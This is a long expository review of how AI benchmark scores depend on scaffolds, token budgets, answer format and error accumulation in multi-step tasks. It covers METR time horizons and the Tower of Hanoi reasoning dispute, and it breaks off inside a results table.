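Some experiments found no clear difference because their samples were small. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. The largest gap Vats and Golev found was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. Their experiment and Arjmandi's could easily have missed a moderate effect. Liu and Han's result for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is stronger evidence because its interval rules out a large average difference.

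For current coding models, switching between good scaffolds seems to change the score little on average. The clearest exceptions occur when a scaffold suits a model poorly, as with OpenCode's handling of long responses.

A model can get similar scores with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested models with six coding scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks with at least one scaffold, and GLM-4.7-F solved 62. But GLM-4.7-F solved 15 tasks with all six, compared with 5 for Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder therefore looks better if the user can pick the best scaffold for each task, while GLM-4.7-F looks more dependable if the scaffold might change. Some of the variation across scaffolds will be luck, since rerunning a model with the same scaffold also changes which tasks it solves.

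### Cost and rankings

Vats and Golev found that OpenCode and Goose differed much more in token use than in success rate. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used about 28,000.

That ratio is probably too high, because Goose's count looks incomplete. Its total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally sends its instructions and the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, and mini-SWE-agent's short instructions alone take 800 tokens. Vats and Golev took Goose's figures from a different kind of record, which doesn't separate input from output, and they acknowledge that the way tokens were counted may contribute to the gap.

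Such mistakes are easy to make. An earlier version of Arjmandi's study counted some reused tokens twice for deepagents, and the records overstated the cost of its runs by roughly five to eight times where usable data existed. In the corrected version, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. Because some records are missing, it is uncertain even which scaffold cost more with Anthropic's model.

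A simple formula shows why token use grows so quickly. Suppose the scaffold sends *P* tokens of instructions at every step, and each step adds *h* tokens to the conversation. Without any trimming, the total input over *n* steps is:

total input = nP + h × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a few extra steps can add more tokens than long instructions do. Liu and Han found that, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code 104. If each step added 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), mini-SWE-agent would use about 10.0 million input tokens and Claude Code about 7.1 million, even though Claude Code's instructions are much longer. In the actual runs, mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens with this model.

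The scaffold's effect on cost varied widely between models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Opus 5.5, the average cost per task differed by less than 10% across the three scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues found bigger effects in results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several benchmarks, often with more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. However, many of these comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as a baseline, and a weak baseline would make the others look good. Most of the specialist scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so their effects are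 hard to separate from those of the tasks.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model appears to be better. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models kept the same order under two scaffolds only about 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do.

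### How much difference a larger budget makes

A scaffold usually stops a run after a certain number of tokens, and that limit can affect the score more than the scaffold's design does. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain in score from exceeding the usual budget, or the top of the usual range where budgets vary.

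| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

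These gains are hard to compare because the budget rose about 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam but less than twofold for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the highest limit, so the gain was small partly because the budget increase was small. The flat result on HealthBench is stronger evidence that a larger budget doesn't help there, since its budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

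The scoring method also favors long runs. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and on most of the benchmarks it got full credit if any of them was correct. A person using the model would usually see only one answer and, if shown several, might not know which to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback on whether each answer was correct, scores fell on most benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception, because models that found a correct solution there tended to keep it. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

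Longer time limits don't always help either. OpenCode had less time than Claude Code in some of Liu and Han's runs on hard tasks. Giving it the same limit removed every timeout but changed the number of tasks solved by only one.

### Multiple choice or free answers

The format of the answer can change a score even when the question stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on 220 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and free-answer. Most of the questions came from tests of safety-related behavior, such as social bias and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's opinion to please them. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

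| Test | Multiple choice | Free answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple choice and free answers moved the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice, at 57.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with free answers, at 75.0%.

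The marking method may also have contributed to the difference, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free-form ones. If the judge were lenient on every test, the MMLU score should have risen too, but it fell. General leniency is therefore unlikely, though the judge had separate instructions for each test and could have been lenient on only some of them.

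The figures also changed between versions of the work. Gringras's earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% on BBQ, a gap of 16.2 points from the free-answer score. The later paper reports the same free-answer score but a gap of 4.8 points, so the revision was larger than the remaining gap.

Gringras found the format effect while studying scaffolds. In a separate experiment with six models, two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by less than a point. A third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce divides a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the results. Almost all the parts were missing the answer options. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points for four models, but none for Llama 4.

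Averages hid large differences here too. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can change a model's score even when the scaffold's structure stays the same. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed but added strong instructions to review each answer for bias. Accuracy on BBQ fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became more likely to reply that a question had no definite answer, even when the passage contained one.

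## How errors build up in multi-step tasks

In the lighthouse example, a model that got each step right 88% of the time completed 28% of ten-step tasks. That calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds on the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake. These assumptions often don't hold in real tasks. Early mistakes can make later ones more likely, but a model may also notice and fix its mistakes.

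### The product rule

Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, its *step accuracy*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

The *horizon length* is the number of steps the model can complete without error at a stated success rate *s*. Setting pⁿ equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives

H = ln s / ln p

At the usual success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. When mistakes are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. With 99% step accuracy, the horizon is 22 steps at an 80% success rate, but only one step at a 99% success rate.

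*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires raising step accuracy from 50% to 71%, while doubling it from 32 steps to 64 requires raising step accuracy only from 97.9% to 98.9%. If the horizon kept doubling every few months, a benchmark of single steps would show smaller and smaller gains.

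However, those late gains are small only as a share of correct answers. Going from 97.9% to 98.9% nearly halves the number of mistakes, which may be as hard as any earlier improvement. The formula shows why a small gain per step matters so much, but it doesn't imply that such gains are easy to achieve.

### All-or-nothing grading and partial credit

The effect of a better step accuracy on the score depends on the grader. A grader could mark every step separately, in which case the score is just *p*. It could give credit for the share of steps completed before the first mistake, which averages

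p(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

Or it could give credit only for a finished task. For a task of 100 steps, the results are:

| Step accuracy (each step marked separately) | Share of steps before the first mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 63% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

Under all-or-nothing grading, a model's success rate can rise from almost zero to 90% while its accuracy on each step rises by less than five percentage points. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the model had suddenly gained a new ability. Partial credit shows the improvement earlier and distinguishes a model that fails at step 95 from one that fails at step 2. But it can overstate how useful the model is, since a user who needs the finished result may get nothing from the first 94 steps.

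Step scores can also favor models that stop early. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Of the five models tested, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes. Dividing the number of correct steps by the number the task requires, instead of the number the model attempted, would remove this advantage, but many agent tasks don't have a fixed number of steps.

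In failed runs, people labeled 32% to 65% of the steps as wrong, depending on the benchmark. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of a single mistake. But their labeling rule counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the model corrects it, so one early mistake could produce the same figures.

### When early mistakes lead to later ones

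A model might fail a long task because it has no workable plan, because it lacks a fact, or because it slips while carrying out a plan it knows. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates the slips by supplying the plan and the facts:

1. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99.
2. Each turn names one word.
3. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

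If "apple" were 12 and "river" were −30, for example, the total would go from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

Seven open models attempted this task and had to answer directly, without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95%, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

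Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own wrong answers could have caused the decline. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt them, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for the large models too.

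Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text plausibly may follow a list of wrong totals with another wrong total.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely text. Another is that the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so it can't influence later turns. Hiding old turns from a model that didn't reason also helped, which fits the second explanation. This works for the running-total task because the model needs only the latest total, but in other tasks it could remove information the model needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less successful because the checks used up context and contained mistakes.

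Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, the leading models of 2025 could handle these numbers of steps with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
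| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The step accuracies in the last column, 99.8% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, are only rough averages because they come from applying the product rule backwards. The long task makes the difference between the models obvious, while a test of single additions would need tens of thousands of items to measure it well. A short program would do the whole sum without error, so the result describes what these models could do without a code interpreter.

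It is less certain how often self-conditioning causes failures in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier behavior, or it may be unable to come up with a better search.

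### When the error rate rises with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a formula for tasks in which each step is riskier than the last. They suppose that the chance of a mistake at step *i*, given that all earlier steps were correct, grows in a straight line:

ε(i) = ε₀ + γi/L

Here ε₀ is a baseline error rate, and γ/L is the amount the error rate grows with each step. The chance of getting all *m* steps right is the product of the terms 1 − ε(i). Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, that product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the error rates. Adding them up gives

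P(no mistakes in m steps) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L)

The first term in the exponent is essentially the product rule. The second grows with the square of the number of steps, so it matters mainly in long tasks. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the paper uses ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. At 30 steps, the exponent is −(30 × 0.02) − (0.001 × 30 × 31/2) = −1.065, which gives a predicted success rate of 34%.

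| Steps | Formula with a constant error rate of 2% | Formula with a rising error rate | GPT-4o's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% | below 10% beyond 50 steps |

With these values, the formula predicts that the success rate falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%. The measured horizon ranged from 19 to 31 steps across the twelve models tested.

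Guo, Wu and Yiu chose the parameters to fit GPT-4o's results, so the close match in the table is not an independent test. Better evidence comes from a comparison on 5,000 puzzles, where a curve with the squared term fitted significantly better than one with a constant error rate. The formula also sets an upper limit on the chance of a run with no mistakes, but the grader checked only the final result, which a model can get right after correcting its mistakes.

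The puzzles may explain part of the decline. The model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbors, and the depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so any puzzle deeper than that has 12 or 16 items to keep track of. The model also has to choose its own steps, unlike in the running-total task, so some failures may come from poor planning.

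On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by written reasoning and 76% to 94% when given an exact solver as a tool. The solver found the whole answer, so the model only had to pass on the puzzle and copy out the result. The remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that the gap between these scores is an upper limit on what a tool would add. A code interpreter would be a stricter test because the model would have to write the solver, as in Koplow and colleagues' bit-row task.

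They attribute the rising error rate to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its text. Attention spreads over more of the text as it grows, and in five open models, accuracy was lower when the spread was wider. But both change with depth, so the wider spread may not cause the lower accuracy. They estimate that the wider spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions and gained only 0.9 points. They take this as a sign of a built-in limit, but one small model is weak evidence for a limit on all transformers.

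Many of the twelve models are old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newest are Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models from 2025. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons could be longer at higher effort. A horizon measured in steps applies only to the model and kind of step tested, so 19 to 31 steps can't be a general limit on written reasoning. GPT-5, for example, managed 2,176 additions in a row.

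### How recovery breaks the product rule

A mistake ruins the task only if nobody catches it. If a model repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective error rate per step is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

A model with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine mistakes in ten has the same 50% horizon, about 693 steps, as a model with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

Checkpoints make retries much more effective. A model with 99% step accuracy completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Three attempts at the whole task raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. If a reliable check instead follows every ten steps, and the model may attempt each block of ten up to three times, each block succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. Software tests can act as checkpoints, which is one reason an agent can finish a long programming task that it would be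 very unlikely to finish under the product rule.

Fan, Chen and colleagues had people label agents' runs and found that 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, so a mistake doesn't always make a run fail. An agent can fix some mistakes, for example by rewriting a faulty function, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

For retries to work, mistakes must also be partly random. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied a case where they aren't, using a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of *n* colored pieces must swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt included the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

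One way to prevent early mistakes from affecting later moves is to make each move in a separate call to the model, showing it only the current position. This usually worked better than having the model write out the whole solution. But the model then has no record of its earlier moves, so it can't discover that one of them was wrong. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve puzzles beyond n = 11, which takes 143 moves.

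The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. Applying the product rule to the average step accuracy therefore overestimates its chance of finishing. Suppose a model makes 192 moves perfectly and gets each of three hard moves right 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 98.9%, and raising that to the 195th power gives a 12% chance of finishing. The real chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

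Voting among several answers doesn't help with such moves. If a model chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong move more likely to win. Voting works far better on the Tower of Hanoi, another puzzle in the study, because the error rate is low on every move.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model look ahead. When its answers for a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The method picks the move that gets a clear lead across these attempts. Looking ahead can reveal that a move was a mistake. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, which takes 195 moves. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it.

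The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a second model might catch mistakes that the first keeps making. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it made as many moves as it could before restarting from the new position than when it made each move in isolation.

### Instructions split over several messages

A task can also become longer because the user explains it a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting ordinary benchmark questions into pieces. One question asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

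Across six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, fifteen models averaged about 90% when given the full instructions at once and 65% when the instructions were split across turns. The drop appeared even in conversations of only two turns, and it affected both small open models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

Laban and colleagues simulated each conversation repeatedly to separate the loss into a drop in *aptitude*, which is how well a model does in its best conversations, and a rise in *unreliability*, which is the gap between its best and worst ones. Aptitude fell only a little, while unreliability rose sharply.

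The cause resembles self-conditioning, because an early guess stayed in the context and influenced everything after it. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even when new information contradicted it.

Models with split instructions had one advantage in the test. The conversation ended as soon as any answer was correct, so they often had several chances, while models with full instructions had one. However, a small language model played the user, and errors in the simulation could have lowered scores. Laban and colleagues found simulation errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%, too few to explain a 25-point drop. All the tested models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop for current models is uncertain.

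### Measuring length in human working time

Steps are easy to count in a puzzle but not in a task such as fixing a bug. METR instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't the time the model spends working.

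METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, adding 2,176 numbers is not a long task either, because several people could each add some of them. The two kinds of horizon therefore measure different things.

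If every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of one eighth. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than constant risk would predict.

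Differences between tasks can explain this. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of a set of tasks and has 98% step accuracy on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the product rule predicts that it will complete 13% of 200-step tasks. It would actually complete 51%, nearly all of them from the easy half. METR saw a similar division with GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depended heavily on the particular task as well as on the task's length.

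The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and long tasks are also more likely to have human times that were guessed instead of measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people 8 hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

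Measured time horizons also depend on how the results are analyzed. METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

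In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is approximate because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

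Much of this ability depends on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the same model's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without a chain of thought. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much reasoning adds.

Most of METR's tasks have results that a program can check, and models do worse on work that requires judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for it to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. According to Faisal, METR rated the work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

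Horizons also seem much shorter on the everyday work of AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real tasks, taken from internal OpenAI and Google data, with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on a separate index, not from METR's own tests. But OpenAI also says its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones, and tidier tasks with clearer goals would explain at least part of such a gap.

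## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The stack starts on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the player has to rebuild it on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In 2025 the puzzle became central to an argument about whether AI models can reason, because a model could fail completely or score perfectly depending on what the task asked for.

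A short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks, N:

1. Use this same procedure to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Use the procedure again to move the other N − 1 disks on top of it.

Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. The procedure for solving the puzzle is recursive, meaning that it uses itself, and a program of about five lines can list the moves for any N.

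A model could know the procedure and write the program, but still make a mistake when writing out thousands of moves without running the program. The dispute is mostly about which of these abilities a failed attempt shows that the model lacks.

### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had no tools, could write up to 64,000 tokens, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole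 attempt.

Accuracy fell to almost zero on every type of puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower nearly every time but almost never solved towers of eight or more disks. Models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, fell behind on medium ones, and also failed on the large ones. Beyond a certain size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

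Putting the solving algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models struggle to carry out logical steps, not only to find a plan. This conclusion is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since the recursive procedure determines every move. It is weaker for Checkers Jumping, where the supplied algorithm tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

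The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, models typically made about 100 correct moves before their first error. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, the first error came at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training.

### Is the collapse just accumulated error?

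DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solved the eight-disk tower on 18.2% of attempts. By the product rule, that implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move, which would give these results for other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A steady error rate of less than 1% therefore looks like a sudden collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. The real drop was probably steeper than a steady error rate would produce. In a later experiment, DeepSeek-R1 solved seven disks in all five attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were 43%. Its error rate may have risen with the length of the solution, as in the other long tasks described earlier.

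Some critics blamed the failures on sampling, the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model failed at eight disks, where it had reached 18.2% with sampling, and they concluded that sampling was not the main cause.

This shows that the model can fail without random sampling, but little else. There is only one eight-disk starting position, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one. A model with an 18.2% success rate would fail a single attempt about 82% of the time. Mistakes can also accumulate without randomness, because a model's most probable token is sometimes wrong.

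*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests more directly whether errors accumulate. It asks for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labels the disks in a random order so that a memorized solution doesn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and a larger tower can't explain the drop because the number of disks never changed. The results fit a formula in which small random errors add up. This makes it less necessary to explain the drop by a separate breakdown in reasoning, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

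### Asking for a program

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Its strongest point is that Apple's River Crossing test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and gave the models a zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these items, but point out that the models mostly failed even on solvable puzzles, starting at three pairs.

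Lawsen also argues that long solutions don't fit within the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Apple's revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The example cited, an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long", doesn't show how often this happened.

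Lawsen also asked four models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, compared with roughly 330,000 for the full list of moves. He gives no success rates and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable result. Asking for 15 disks is also no harder than asking for three, because the same program solves both. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the answer.

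Lawsen later described the comment as "obvious satire" that other people had taken for real research (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and The Decoder reports that it was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg notes that it still contained some genuine criticisms. The River Crossing error is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on what Lawsen intended. But to accept the program test, readers would have to trust an experiment with almost no reported data.

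### Writing the moves in stages

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether shorter answers would help. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

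This is good evidence that output length alone didn't cause the collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go further and attribute the failures to the complexity of the puzzle's positions. But splitting the answer into stages doesn't reduce the number of moves the model must get right. It also requires the model to work out how far through the solution it is at the start of each stage.

Their River Crossing results were very different. They tested only solvable puzzles, meaning those where the boat holds at least four people or where there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat that holds *k* people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

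The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four lets the model repeat one simple pattern for all 197 crossings. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such pattern works, so the model has to search. Even so, Gemini had little trouble with any of the puzzles that used a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs. Failing at three pairs was therefore a weakness of the particular models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

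### Adding tools

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the models lacked a way to act, not the ability to reason. They tested this on River Crossing instead of the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat that held three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs by writing a program that searched through the possible crossings.

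With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search becomes too large. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty shortcut and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it switched to moving people in pairs after its simulation of the crossings showed that the first method failed. The evidence comes from only a handful of chat sessions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

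A better comparison comes from Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, who gave four models five attempts at each puzzle size under several conditions. In one condition, the model wrote a program and Python ran it. In another, the model wrote a program and then had to trace it itself. In a third, it could spread its answer over as many as five turns, with notes to carry its progress forward. These are DeepSeek-R1's successes on the Tower of Hanoi, out of five:

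| Disks | No tools | Traces its own program | Notes between turns | Python runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
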